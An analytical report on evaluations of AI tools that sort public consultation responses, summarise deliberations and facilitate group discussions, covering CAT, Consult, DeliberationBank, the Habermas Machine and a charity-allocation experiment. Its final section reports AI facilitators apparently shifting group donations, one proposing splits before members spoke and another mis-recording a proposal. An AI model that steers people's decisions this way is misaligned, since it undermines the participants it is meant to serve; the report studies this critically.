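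Officials won't always make the corrections that reviewers made in these tests. In the UK government's *Government-built “Humphrey” AI tool reviews responses to consultation for first time*, from May 2025, ministers announced that Consult would soon run on major consultations without officials reviewing every response. Officials would still check the themes and could search the sorted responses on a dashboard. But if nobody reviews a response, nobody will add the labels that Consult missed.

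### CAT with and without its labels in view

Unlike the Pathways to Work test, the Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) includes a blind comparison, in which people label the text without seeing the machine's labels. The department developed CAT with the Alan Turing Institute, using Google's Gemini models. CAT first generates themes from several model runs, each of which takes the responses in a different random order, and merges the results. It then sorts the responses into these themes, counting a response towards a theme only if most of the models assign it.

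The blind comparison covered 11 questions and about 9,100 responses. Three of the questions came from a call for ideas on a national transport strategy by the department, whose own researchers labelled the answers. The other eight came from surveys for which the Turing Institute recruited paid online participants and annotators. CAT found 124 of the 165 themes people identified, a recall of 0.75. Recall ranged from 0.57 to 0.85 across the questions.

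The department also tested CAT in live pilots covering 32 questions and about 198,000 responses. Officials started from CAT's list of themes, read a random sample of responses, and edited the list. Recall against the edited list was 0.90. For seven questions, social researchers reviewed a sample of 720 responses and changed any labels they disagreed with.

| Measure | Blind comparison | Live pilots |
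|---|---|---|
| Theme list: recall | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Theme list: precision | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| Labels on responses: recall | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Labels on responses: precision | 0.71 | 0.96 |
| Labels on responses: F1 | 0.75 | 0.93 |

(The department averaged F1 over individual responses, so it differs slightly from the harmonic mean of the two figures above it.)

The blind precision of 0.50 means that half of CAT's themes had no match on the human list. Some may have been real themes that people overlooked or thought too minor to list, and others may have been hallucinations. The department didn't distinguish between these explanations.

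Labelling errors can distort a theme's reported size by much more than CAT's published confidence intervals suggest. CAT calculates a 95% confidence interval for each theme's share by resampling the responses 1,000 times. The interval covers chance variation in who replied but not labelling errors. With 25,600 responses, the average for the pilot on driving-test bookings, a theme present in 10% of them would have an interval of about 0.4 percentage points either way. If CAT labelled that theme with the blind recall of 0.90 and precision of 0.71, it would report a share of 12.7% (10% × 0.90 / 0.71). But the department's guidance encourages officials to write "a dominant view was" instead of exact percentages, which makes an error of this size less harmful.

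The department also tried using the model's certainty to flag doubtful labels. That failed because the model appeared nearly certain about every label tested, including ones that human reviewers thought were wrong.

### Is the gap anchoring?

Anchoring is a reviewer's tendency to stay close to the first answer they see. The department acknowledges that it could have affected the live pilots, and the figures fit that explanation. Recall for labels on responses is almost the same in both designs, but precision rises from 0.71 when people worked blind to 0.96 when they saw CAT's labels. Reviewers who saw the labels kept nearly all of them, while people who worked blind left out many that CAT had assigned.

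In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) directly measured how seeing AI suggestions affects annotators' labels. They took 200 excerpts from community conversations in New York about vaccine decisions and local resources during the pandemic, and had five paid online annotators label each excerpt using a list of 20 themes. Some annotators worked unaided, and others saw labels that GPT-4 had suggested. A theme counted if at least three of the five chose it. GPT-4's labels had an average F1 of 0.47 when compared with those of the unaided annotators, and 0.79 when compared with those of annotators who had seen its suggestions.

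The suggestions also changed what a reader would learn about the community. Annotators who saw them found 19 excerpts in which someone based a vaccine decision on data, compared with four found by unaided annotators. Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the difference, since annotators with suggestions took no less time and didn't fail significantly more of the comprehension checks. They also felt more confident in their answers.

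Schroeder and colleagues caution that crowdworkers may be especially easy to influence. The officials in the CAT pilots knew the policy area, so they might have been more willing to overrule the software. GPT-4 is also an old model, and accepting a suggestion from a better model is more often right.

The rise in precision would also appear if CAT correctly labelled points that people miss and reviewers recognised them once they saw the label. *Agreement Is Not Quality* (2026) offers some support for this explanation. In a blind comparison of human and LLM coding of the same material, an expert preferred the human version 51.5% of the time and the LLM's 48.5%, a difference well within chance. For several codes, the expert preferred the LLM's interpretation even though the human coders agreed with one another. Some of the labels that lowered CAT's blind precision were therefore probably correct.

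Other differences between the two designs contribute to the gap. The two sets of questions did not overlap, as the blind comparison's came from the transport strategy and the Turing Institute's surveys, and those used to score labels in the live pilots came from the driving-test consultation and a survey of residents of Kharkiv. In the blind comparison, CAT had to apply themes that people had written, whereas in the pilots it applied its own themes after officials had edited them, which was probably easier. The department had also upgraded the models before some of the pilots.

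The transport strategy appears in both designs, so its theme lists allow a closer comparison. CAT's blind recall on three questions was 0.64, 0.78 and 0.82, an average of 0.75, while its live recall across 19 questions was 0.84. This gap of 0.09 is smaller than the overall gap of 0.15, and part of it may come from the scoring. In the pilots, recall fell only when officials added an entirely new theme. In the blind comparison, another language model judged whether each human theme matched one of CAT's, and any match it missed lowered CAT's recall.

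The agreement scores on individual responses point more clearly towards anchoring. They use kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. Raw agreement is misleadingly high because most themes are absent from most responses, so two people can agree on nearly everything by leaving most boxes blank.

Two researchers independently labelled 50 responses to one transport-strategy question. The kappa between them was 0.77, while CAT's kappa with the human labels was 0.60. On the Kharkiv survey, where the human labels began as corrections to CAT's, CAT's kappa was 0.92, compared with 0.75 between the researchers. The samples are small and the two questions are very different, but anchoring to CAT's labels would produce this reversal.

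CAT did better when compared with the Turing Institute's annotators. On all eight questions, it agreed with them slightly more than they agreed with one another (kappas of 0.37 to 0.56, compared with 0.34 to 0.54). Anchoring cannot explain this, because the annotators never saw CAT's labels. The result suggests that CAT is about as reliable as a paid online annotator, though it did worse than the department's researchers on the transport-strategy question.

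Consult's F1 scores on a batch of campaign responses differed widely between two reviews. Alongside the main consultation, a campaign linked to an outside website collected answers to its own questions about the benefit changes. Incubator for AI evaluated Consult separately on three of those questions. In the double review, Consult's F1 was about 0.46 against one set of reviewers and 0.42 against the other, while the two sets scored about 0.48 against each other. In the single review that followed, Consult scored about 0.86.

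Seeing Consult's labels cannot by itself explain why the score nearly doubled, because the reviewers saw them in both phases. The rise therefore isn't clear evidence of a larger anchoring effect than the one in the experiment with GPT-4. If the experts revised the campaign themes between the phases, as they did for the main consultation, a better list could account for much of the rise. In the double review, people changed so many labels that the machine's F1 fell below 0.5, which shows that they don't simply accept whatever is on the screen.

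Incubator for AI called the campaign results encouraging and concluded that Consult may exceed the usual level of agreement between people. The score of 0.86 is weak support for that conclusion, because there is no blind comparison to go with it and no comparable score for agreement between reviewers from the same phase.

Anchoring very probably raised the live scores of both tools, but nobody has measured how large the effect is for officials who know their subject. The blind scores better reflect how CAT performs unaided. They may be somewhat too low, because the human answer key also has gaps and some texts have no single right label. According to *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), experts agreed with one another 93% of the time on texts that different LLMs labelled the same way, but only 60% of the time on texts the LLMs labelled differently.

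Disagreement between models is therefore a useful sign of an ambiguous text, but agreement between them doesn't guarantee a correct label. In Schroeder and colleagues' experiment, the labels from GPT-4 and Llama, another language model, had an F1 of 0.62 against each other, but only 0.47 and 0.44 against the unaided annotators. A majority vote like CAT's can remove one model's random mistakes, but it will keep any mistake that most of the models share.

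### When a theme never reaches the list

For *MIMDE*, Francis, Esnaashari and colleagues (2024) asked more than 1,000 people five questions about British policy, including whether to change the voting age and ban parking on pavements. They then tested 20 language models on finding the points people made and matching them to individual responses. The best model at finding points had a recall of 0.80. The highest F1 for matching was only 0.45, partly because a model could not match responses to a point it had missed in the first step.

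People found the task hard too, with all three annotators choosing exactly the same set of points for only 23% of responses. The models are now very old, so their scores are mainly of historical interest, but any tool that makes a list before it sorts has the same weakness.

Suppose a list contains 75% of the real themes, and the software finds 90% of the mentions of each theme on the list. If people mention the missing themes as often as the others, the record will contain 67.5% of all mentions (0.75 × 0.90). The missing themes are likely to be rarer than the rest, in which case the record will lose fewer mentions but still lack a quarter of the themes.

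CAT's blind F1 of 0.75 for labels doesn't include this kind of loss, because the department gave CAT a complete list of themes written by people for that test. The evaluation has no blind score for the two stages together.

When hundreds of people raise a theme, the software has hundreds of chances to notice it in the first stage. But if the theme is still missing once the list is final and the second stage begins, its recall is zero, no matter how many people mention it.

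The main human safeguard in CAT is officials' review of the theme list, which does catch omissions. In the Kharkiv pilot, recall was 0.77 on a final list of 13 themes, so officials had added about three. But officials normally read only a random sample of the responses. The department built a calculator to work out how large the sample should be. In its worked example, with 5,000 responses and 15 themes that each appear in at least 5% of them, officials should start by reading 120 responses. If they find themes that CAT missed, they should keep reading until no new ones appear.

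That sample is large enough for common themes. For rare ones, it usually isn't:

| People who raise a point, out of 5,000 | Chance that a random sample of 120 includes none of them |
|---|---|
| 250 | 0.2% |
| 50 | 30% |
| 5 | 89% |
| 1 | 98% |

CAT therefore runs a separate search for what the Department for Transport calls "golden insights", rare themes that matter for policy but that only a few respondents may have raised. Because the software processes every response, it can find a proposal that people reading only a sample would almost certainly miss. Officials then refine or drop the themes it suggests, and the second stage identifies the responses that contain the remaining ones. In a consultation on AI licences, this kind of search could find a workable alternative that only three engineers had proposed.

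The live pilots ended with 749 golden insights, and CAT had a recall of 0.90 for them. This figure is hard to interpret because officials compiled the final list by editing CAT's suggestions and reading a sample of responses, so they were unlikely to find a rare point that CAT had missed. In the driving-test pilot, recall was 1.00 for both common and rare themes, so officials added nothing to lists drawn from about 25,600 responses per question. CAT may have found everything, but it would have scored the same if it had missed dozens of rare points that never appeared in the samples. The blind comparison didn't score rare themes separately.

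A small pilot on net zero ports gives better evidence because the team reviewed every response, an average of 34 per question. Officials again added no themes, common or rare. They had seen CAT's list first, so anchoring could still have affected their judgement, but any point CAT missed would at least have been in the responses they reviewed.

The department also lets officials reviewing the list remove any theme they consider unimportant for policy. This helps clear out trivial or duplicate themes, but it could also remove a proposal that the officials running the consultation find inconvenient. The evaluation counts a removed theme as the software's error, because it treats the officials' final list as correct.

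### What theme scores show about pros and cons

Neither tool produces an argument record, and a good theme score doesn't guarantee that one would be accurate, because a theme often names a subject without giving a position on it. In an example about the voting age from Francis and colleagues, "Taxes and vote eligibility" is a theme, while "Anyone that pays taxes should be allowed to vote" is a more specific point that could serve as a pro. Software could assign the theme perfectly without identifying which side a respondent was on.

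Many consultation forms ask people to tick "agree" or "disagree" before they explain themselves, so the software doesn't need to work out which side they are on. CAT can use these answers to draw up separate lists of themes for supporters and opponents. Posts in an online discussion usually have no such box, so a discussion classifier has to infer from the text whether each post is for or against.

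The classifier may be fairly good at telling whether a comment supports or opposes a proposal when there is only one. *When Models Disagree* (2026), which studies LLM analysis of public comments, cites a 2024 comparison in which ChatGPT was competitive with human coders at identifying people's stance on an issue but less consistent at identifying themes. In a discussion with several competing ideas, the classifier must also decide which idea a comment supports or opposes. Neither government evaluation tests that step.

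The researchers who corrected CAT's labels found cases where the tool had misread the sentiment of a response, and others where it "read too much between the lines" and assigned a related theme without enough direct evidence. These mistakes would matter more in a record of arguments than in a list of themes. If someone writes, "Wonderful, another form for start-ups to fill in," a theme classifier that misses the sarcasm can still file the remark correctly under paperwork, but a discussion classifier would record a pro for licensing when the writer meant a con.

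An average score can also hide large differences between labels. *Agreement Is Not Quality* concludes that LLMs did better than people on 12 of its codes, that 15 needed human expertise, and that only four were suitable for full automation. The developer of a discussion classifier would therefore need to publish a separate score for each label and, ideally, for each side of the debate.

The results on omission apply much better to argument records. Ideas have the same role there that themes have in Consult and CAT, because each pro or con must attach to an idea. If the software fails to list the proposal to make developers pay for damage, the objection that a bankrupt company pays for nothing has no proper place on the map. The software may then drop the objection or list it as a pro of licensing. A reviewer who checks the map one entry at a time could approve that label without learning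 that anyone had proposed liability.

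## Do AI summaries leave out minority views?

Officials may read a summary instead of a full list of themes or arguments, and an AI facilitator may post one halfway through a discussion. A summary is shorter than an argument record, so it leaves more out. Studies of consultation-style opinions and of parliamentary debates found that summaries left out more of some people's views than of others'. However, a system called the Habermas Machine gave minorities slightly more weight than their share of the group.

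### DeliberationBank

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* draws on 3,000 opinions from people in the United States, 300 on each of ten questions. The topics included tariffs, refugee policy, tipping and how AI had changed people's lives. Five language models wrote 750 summaries of these opinions. Another 4,500 people each wrote their own opinion, rated one summary from 1 to 5, and compared it with a second. They judged how well it reflected their perspective (its "representativeness"), how informative and neutral it was, and whether policymakers should use it. The full dataset is called DeliberationBank.

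They used these judgements to train a small model, DeliberationJudge, which predicts how a person with a given opinion would rate a given summary. DeliberationJudge then scored summaries by 18 language models on a scale from 0 to 1. The models' overall scores ranged only from 0.55 to 0.62.

To study minority opinions, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions, one about the Trump administration's tariffs and one about AI in people's lives. They asked each participant whether their opinion differed from that of most people in the country. Every model's summaries scored lower for the people who said yes. A revised version of the paper adds a second definition of a minority opinion, as an outlier among those collected.

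| Definition of a minority opinion | Gap on tariffs | Gap on AI in people's lives |
|---|---|---|
| The participant thinks most people disagree | Up to 0.08 | About 0.02 |
| The opinion is an outlier | 0.03 | 0.04 |

Across all ten topics, the gap for outliers was about 0.036. The two minorities overlapped by less than 10%, so most people who feel outnumbered don't write something unusual.

These gaps are modest. One point on the original five-point rating equals 0.125 on DeliberationJudge's scale, so the largest gap is about two-thirds of a point and the average gap for outliers is less than a third of a point. Even a perfectly proportional summary might produce a gap. If it spends three paragraphs on the majority's view and one sentence on a view that 5% of people hold, the 5% may well feel less represented. The prompt asked for an overall summary and did not mention minority views, so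 the results show what the models do by default.

The gaps depend on DeliberationJudge, which is only moderately accurate. Its rank correlation with human ratings of representativeness was 0.47, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means an identical ranking. On two new questions, the correlation fell to 0.20. Random errors would largely cancel out over 1,000 opinions, but a systematic error would not. If DeliberationJudge tends to miss an unusual point when the summary rewords it, unusual opinions will score lower even when the summary includes them.

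General-purpose language models matched human judgements less closely. Given the same instructions as the human raters, none had a correlation with those judgements above 0.4. With five examples, GPT-5 reached 0.42 on representativeness but only 0.12 on informativeness. Newer models may do better, but an organiser who asks a chatbot whether a summary represents everyone shouldn't assume that the participants would agree with its answer.

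A test in the appendix of the paper's revised version found that the order of the opinions had no effect. The paper's introduction nevertheless also lists sensitivity to order among its findings, and *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) repeats the claim.

### Who goes missing from parliamentary summaries

Order did matter in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (Cunningham, Cross and Greene, 2025), which examines AI summaries of 50 European Parliament debates from 2005 and 2006. The study distinguishes inclusion bias, where summaries systematically omit what a group of speakers said, from hallucination bias, where they systematically attribute to the group things it did not say.

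Standard measures of summary quality are poor at detecting either. Cunningham and his co-authors illustrate this with a toy debate in which John supports spending more on doughnuts, Paul calls the proposal a waste of money, and Ringo would rather buy pastries. BERTScore, a common measure, compares the meaning of the whole summary with that of the whole debate. It gave a summary that omitted Ringo a higher score (0.71) than a legitimate paraphrase that included all three speakers (0.62).

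Their alternative checks the summary one speaker at a time. A second language model reads only the summary and reconstructs what a named speaker said. BERTScore then compares this reconstruction with the original speech. Low recall suggests inclusion bias, and low precision suggests hallucination bias. On the toy debate, the summary that left out Ringo now scored 0.51, below the paraphrase at 0.56. Three experts checked the reconstructions for 30 speakers and found them 96% accurate.

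Cunningham and colleagues applied this method to 2,000 summaries by five models. Speakers in the middle of a debate fared worst when a model summarised the whole transcript in one step. Two Claude models favoured early speakers, while two small open models, Phi-4 and Gemma 3, favoured late ones and left out many of those in the middle. GPT-5 showed much less of this bias.

The summaries also represented speakers of languages with less text online less well, although this effect was smaller than that of speaking order. It appeared even when the models worked from the Parliament's official English translations. Those translations may have lost some content, and the software that compares texts across languages is less reliable for these languages, so the summarisers may not account for the whole gap.

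The Claude summaries also represented speakers from left-of-centre parties better than other speakers, mainly because they included more of what those speakers said. This is a clear example of inclusion bias, with unequal recall between the sides of a debate.

The researchers tried two remedies. The simpler one, telling the model to "give equal attention to all speakers", had no significant effect on the order bias.

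The other remedy was to break the task into steps. The model first summarised each speech separately, listing its issues, positions, arguments and proposals. In the fuller version, it then combined all the issues into one summary, all the positions into another, and so on, before writing the final text. This reduced the order bias in all five models. The regression coefficients that Cunningham and colleagues report for Claude Sonnet 4 imply the following scores, on a scale where 1 would be a perfect match with the speech:

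| When the person spoke | Whole debate in one step | Step-by-step method |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| Middle | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| Last | 0.22 | 0.28 |

The gap between the first speaker and the middle one falls from 0.29 to 0.12. Nearly half of that drop comes from representing the first speaker less accurately.

Summarizing in steps did not remove the language gap or the party gap. With Phi-4, the party gap became measurable only after the order bias had shrunk, because the one-step summaries had left out so many speakers that the parties could not be compared.

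These results apply quite well to discussion classifiers, because the headings in the step-by-step method closely resemble issues, ideas, pros and cons. A classifier that labels each post separately will probably miss less of the middle of a long thread than a one-step summariser would. But sorting the content this way doesn't stop a model from extracting more from one side's posts than from the other's.

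### The Habermas Machine

In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) describe an AI mediator they built mainly at Google DeepMind. They named it after Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher who proposed that rational people would agree if they deliberated under ideal conditions.

Participants, usually in groups of five, each write a short opinion in private on a question such as whether to lower the voting age. They never talk to one another. One language model drafts 16 possible group statements from these opinions. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and the system picks a winner by counting the predicted rankings as votes. It repeats this simulated election to produce several statements, which the members then rank themselves.

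The members then write private critiques of the statement they ranked highest. The machine uses the critiques to write revised statements, which the members also rank. Finally, they choose between the top-ranked initial statement and the top-ranked revised one. In the three main experiments, they preferred the revised statement 64% to 68% of the time.

To compare the machine with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each to mediate. The mediators received training and could earn a bonus for each statement the group preferred. Participants chose the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%. However, the mediators were not professionals, and this experiment had no round of critiques. Outside raters thought the machine captured the majority's perspective better but saw no significant difference in whether the statements included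 the minority's view.

The researchers also measured how much weight each side's opinions had in the statements. They converted every opinion and statement into numbers that represent its meaning, and used these to place it on a line between "disagree" and "agree". They calculated what mixture of majority and minority opinions would put a statement where it was. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average. Their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the initial statements, which rose to 0.36 after the critiques.

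Suppose the majority's opinions average +1 on this line and the minority's average −1. A minority weight of 0.29 puts the initial statement at +0.42 (0.71 − 0.29), and a minority weight of 0.36 puts the revised one at +0.28. The revised statement is closer to the minority but still on the majority's side.

This measure shows which way a statement leans, but not which reasons it contains. A statement's score could move from +0.42 to +0.28 if the machine added that some members have serious doubts, without saying what the doubts are. So the finding is good evidence that the machine did not ignore minorities, but much weaker evidence that it recorded their arguments.

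### Why the results differ

The results differ partly because the studies measure different things. DeliberationBank estimates how well people would feel represented, the parliamentary study checks how much of a speech the summary keeps, and the Habermas Machine's weights describe a position on a line. The same summary could do well on one measure and badly on another.

The Habermas Machine ran on Chinchilla, an older model than the ones in the other two studies, so better technology does not explain its result. How the researchers trained and used it probably mattered more.

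Group size probably explains much of this. In a group of five, even a lone dissenter writes about a fifth of the text the model reads. Among 1,000 opinions, a minority of 20 writes about a fiftieth. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that the results may not generalise to much larger groups, and warn that seeking endorsement from a large group could produce short, bland statements.

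They suggest dividing 1,000 residents among 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine would find common ground at each table, then within each cluster of ten tables, and finally across the clusters. People could inspect the statements at every level, which would make errors easier to find.

Repeated summarising could still remove a rare argument. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 residents make the same argument and the organisers seat everyone at random. About 60 tables will have nobody who makes it, and only eight or nine will have two or more people who do. If each table's statement keeps only the points that at least two members raised, the argument will appear in fewer than one table's statement per cluster on average. A similar rule at the next level would then remove it from most or all of the clusters' statements.

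The round of critiques probably helped too, since the minority's weight exceeded its share only after that round. In a separate experiment with 50 groups, participants ranked revised statements higher when the machine was given their critiques than when it was not. The people whose opinions went into the DeliberationBank summaries had no chance to critique them. In an ordinary consultation, a summary can also reach officials before any contributor has seen it. A critique round would let contributors point out omissions, if they came back to read the draft.

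Training may also have contributed. The DeliberationBank summaries came from general-purpose models given a plain prompt, while the Habermas Machine was trained on earlier participants' ratings and rankings to write statements that a whole group would endorse. According to the 2026 paper by Tessler and colleagues, the simulated election did the most to increase this endorsement.

An election can still treat a minority unfairly. Every member's predicted ranking counts equally, so three people who agree can outvote the other two. The vote also cannot add an objection that none of the 16 drafts mentions, and the 2026 paper notes that the machine had no special mechanism to make those drafts diverse or representative. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) criticises the machine on similar grounds and proposes building fairness into the writing itself,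 by searching for wording that gives the least satisfied person the best possible result.

Endorsement is an imperfect sign that a statement represents everyone. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) argues that participants' rankings can't show whether they reasoned their way to common ground or the model merely found wording they could all accept. A model can find such wording by leaving out the argument that divides the group. Some critics doubt that deliberation should aim at consensus at all, including Volpe, whose objection *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports. Whether or not it should, a record of pros and cons has to keep the divisive arguments, so endorsement is the wrong thing to maximise when training a discussion classifier.

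### Rare views and rare arguments

An argument that few people make can support a view that many people hold, so a rare argument is not the same as a minority view. Suppose 1,000 people discuss licences for AI developers, and 400 oppose the idea. Of these, 399 complain about the cost. The other points out that inspectors would need access to unreleased models, which would give thieves another place to steal them from.

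Only ten other participants want to ban the training of such models altogether. They argue that nobody can predict what a new model will be able to do, and many supporters of licensing make the same argument.

A summary of public opinion is meant to show how much support each position has, so it can reasonably give the ban little space. Leaving the point about theft out of a record of pros and cons is much harder to justify. Officials can check whether inspectors would need that access and how to secure it, and the answer doesn't depend on how many people raised the question. The record should therefore list the argument once. A separate count can show that only one person made it, so that readers don't mistake it for a widespread concern.

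If the software keeps every distinct argument, a large consultation could produce a list too long for anyone to finish reading. The software can shorten the list by merging duplicates or moving rare arguments to a second page, without dropping every argument made fewer than a set number of times.

Most of the evidence on minorities concerns minority views rather than rare arguments. The Habermas Machine's weights describe positions for and against, and DeliberationBank's first definition is based on whether people say most others disagree with them. Its second definition, based on outliers, probably comes closer to capturing rare arguments, though an opinion can also be an outlier because of its style or because it is off topic.

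van der Meer, Jonker and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Analysis of Diversity in Argument Summarization*, tested rare arguments more directly. They gave ChatGPT and several specialised programs the task of matching arguments to key points, using three datasets, one of which came from a public consultation on COVID-19 policy. ChatGPT did worse on the least common key points in all three. The model is now very old, so the size of the drop says little about current systems. One specialised program's performance hardly fell on one of the datasets, which suggests that software need not be worse at recognising rare points.

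The researchers also checked whether rare arguments contain something new. In the COVID-19 consultation, 64% of the noun phrases in arguments for the less common key points never appeared in arguments for the more common ones. This is only a rough sign of new ideas, because people can express an old idea in new words and the dataset had just 200 arguments. The share of noun phrases in arguments for the more common points that never appeared in arguments for the less common ones was even higher, at 79%. Still, the 64% figure is consistent with the possibility that a summary of the most frequent points could leave out ideas as well as repetitions.

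A standard test may not reveal this problem. Van der Meer and colleagues point out that most research on key point analysis uses a dataset that leaves out key points with few matching arguments. A program can therefore score well without showing that it can handle an argument made by only one or two people. Software can search for such arguments deliberately, as CAT does when it looks for "golden insights", but a developer would need a test set that includes them to measure how many the search misses.

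## Do AI facilitators change what groups decide?

If an AI facilitator influences what people say, it can tilt a discussion even when the record of that discussion is perfect. To test for this influence, researchers can give similar groups the same choice, add an AI facilitator to some of them, and compare their decisions. In one such experiment, groups decided how to divide real money among charities.

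### The charity experiment

In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) recruited 846 people online and put them in groups of three to help divide $7,200 among nine charities. They counted 879 participants because some people took part twice.

Each group held three discussions, each about three of the charities, so it considered every charity once. Before a discussion, members privately entered the percentage they would give to each charity. They then chatted by text for five minutes and privately entered their final percentages. The average of the three final answers was the group's decision.

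The first study, with 204 participants, compared three small models from 2025: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5 mini. Each had the same short instruction to help the group agree on an exact split. The second study, with 675 participants in 225 groups, used only Gemini. Each group had three discussions in random order: one without a facilitator, one with a facilitator that summarised, and one with a "principles" facilitator. The principles facilitator stepped in when it detected a problem from a list of common ones, such as a silent member or hasty agreement. It was instructed not to introduce ideas, and the summariser was instructed not to suggest percentages.

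The main outcome was consensus, which the researchers measured with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the average squared difference between members' percentages for the same charity. D_e is the average squared difference between all nine percentages in the group, regardless of member or charity. The researchers converted α to a score of (300α + 100) / 4, which is 100 for complete agreement and 25 for the agreement expected by chance.

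This score depends on how lopsided the split is as well as how closely the members agree. If each member gives 34% to a different charity and 33% to each of the other two, they differ by at most one point on any charity, but D_o is 0.67, D_e is 0.5, and they score 0. Members who choose 80/20/0, 70/30/0 and 60/40/0 differ by up to 20 points but score about 95. Groups with higher scores had more influence on the real donation, so the payout in effect favoured lopsided splits.

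The score also doesn't show which charity benefits. Two groups whose members agree completely both score 100, even if one gives everything to ocean clean-up and the other to eye surgery.

The second study produced these averages:

| Measure | No facilitator | Summarising facilitator | Principles facilitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus before discussion | 51.8 | 50.4 | 51.1 |
| Consensus after discussion | 80.7 | 82.2 | 77.5 |
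| Gain in consensus | 28.9 | 31.8 | 26.4 |
| "I felt heard and understood" (1 to 5) | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Messages from the three participants | 15.0 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| Inequality (variance in messages per person) | 2.22 | 2.39 | 2.14 |

Neither facilitator made a significant difference to consensus. Consensus had little room to increase, since at least half of the discussions without a facilitator ended in complete agreement.

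### Which charities gained or lost

The facilitators seemed to change where some of the money went. Groups gave the Global Fund for Women 5.5 percentage points less with the principles facilitator than with none, and 3.8 points less with the summariser (p < 0.001 for both). With three charities in each discussion, the average share is 33%, so 5.5 points is about a sixth of that.

If every group had counted equally, the two shifts together would have cost the charity about $65. It still received $838, a little more than an equal ninth of the total. Someone looking only at the final payments would have had no reason to suspect a shift.

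In the first study, another charity, the International Fund for Animal Welfare, appeared to gain in groups with Gemini. But every discussion in that study had a facilitator, so the "all-human baseline" must have come from other groups, presumably those in the second study. Random assignment within each study doesn't rule out other differences between groups from separate studies.

Parisi and colleagues call the analysis of these shifts exploratory, and they chose their sample size to detect changes in consensus. Two facilitators and nine charities make 18 comparisons, so one or two might look significant by chance. The paper reports no confidence intervals for the shifts and no correction for the number of tests. Both results for the Global Fund for Women would still be significant after a standard Bonferroni correction, which would require p to be below about 0.003.

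More seriously, the paper doesn't specify whether the test treated each person or each group as a separate observation. Members who have just agreed on a split give nearly the same final answer, so three of them provide little more information than one. If the test counted people, and everyone in a group gave the same answer, a result reported as p = 0.001 should be about p = 0.06. The comparison also used only final percentages. Subtracting each member's initial answer would have removed any difference in how much the groups liked the charity to begin with.

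The finding is therefore a good reason to run a larger test, but it's weak evidence about how far facilitators shift decisions in general. The setting may also have made people unusually easy to influence. They had five minutes, probably few strong views about these charities, and an incentive to agree, so any split the facilitator repeated was a convenient one to settle on.

Parisi and colleagues suggest repetition as the explanation. They concluded from the transcripts that facilitators often restated a participant's unusual proposal, which could make it more prominent and seem more legitimate. In one discussion, a participant wanted to give half the money to each of two animal charities and nothing to an orphans' charity, but was willing to change. Another had given the orphans 20%. Gemini mentioned the 50/50/0 split in five messages in a row, asking members to confirm it, and the group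 adopted it. But Gemini also asked twice whether anyone wanted to keep some money for the orphans, and all three members had favoured the animals from the start.

The explanation doesn't fit the main result very well. If restating proposals caused the shift, the summariser should have had the larger effect, but the principles facilitator's effect was larger. Repetition also doesn't explain why the Global Fund for Women lost money, because a facilitator can repeat an unusually high proposal as easily as an unusually low one.

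GPT-5 mini had more direct ways to influence a group. In one discussion, it offered three splits before anyone had expressed a preference, and a participant chose the one it had labelled "urgent need".

Later in the same discussion, the facilitator made an error much like a misplaced label. A participant wrote "40-40-20" and explained that the 20 was for the rainforest charity. The facilitator recorded it as 40, which raised the charity's share of the proposed compromise from 14% to 21%. The discussion ended four seconds later, before anyone could object.

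### Feeling included

Most participants in the second study preferred having a facilitator. When they explained why, 90 of those who chose the summariser and 106 of those who chose the principles facilitator mentioned inclusivity, saying for example that the facilitator "made sure everyone was heard".

The measurements don't support that impression. Participants wrote slightly fewer messages when a facilitator was present, and their participation remained about as uneven (see table). The principles facilitator detected uneven participation and selected "invite quiet voices" as the remedy 251 times, though it didn't always post a message when it did so. In the first study, Gemini wrote an average of 539 words per discussion, more than four times as many as the three people combined.

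Even the participants' own ratings don't show a gain. After each discussion, they rated how heard and understood they felt, and the average was 4.5 without a facilitator and 4.4 with either one. People may have appreciated a facilitator that mentioned them by name and restated their views, but still felt heard without one. Ratings this close to the top of the scale also leave little room for improvement.

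The study shows that people preferred facilitation in conditions where one charity's share appears to have fallen, so participants' satisfaction is an unreliable test of whether a facilitator tilted the outcome. The paper's abstract also states that participants reported greater trust in the process under the same conditions where outcomes shifted, but the published questionnaire has no question about trust.

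Counting messages is also a limited measure of inclusion. Someone who persuades the others with one message has more influence than someone who writes ten and persuades nobody, but the study's measure of inequality doesn't capture that difference.

### Groups with a right answer to find

*Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing a facilitator that keeps a record of pros and cons. In the study, 281 groups of five had to choose one of three invented cities to host a sporting event. Each member received only some of the facts. The full set favoured Eldoron, but each member's own facts favoured Myloria, so the group had to pool what its members knew to find the best city.

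GPT-4o, now a very old model, facilitated 70 of the groups. Its instructions were to make sure everyone shared what they knew and to "act as a scoreboard", keeping track of pros and cons. These groups mentioned 2.9 more facts on average than groups without a facilitator. Every member contributed a new fact in 61% of the groups with a facilitator, compared with 39% of those without one.

The extra facts didn't lead to better decisions. Eldoron won in 23% of the groups with the AI and 31% of those with no facilitator, a difference that could easily be chance. But with only 70 groups in each condition, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 23 points lower to 6 points higher, so the experiment can't rule out a substantial effect.

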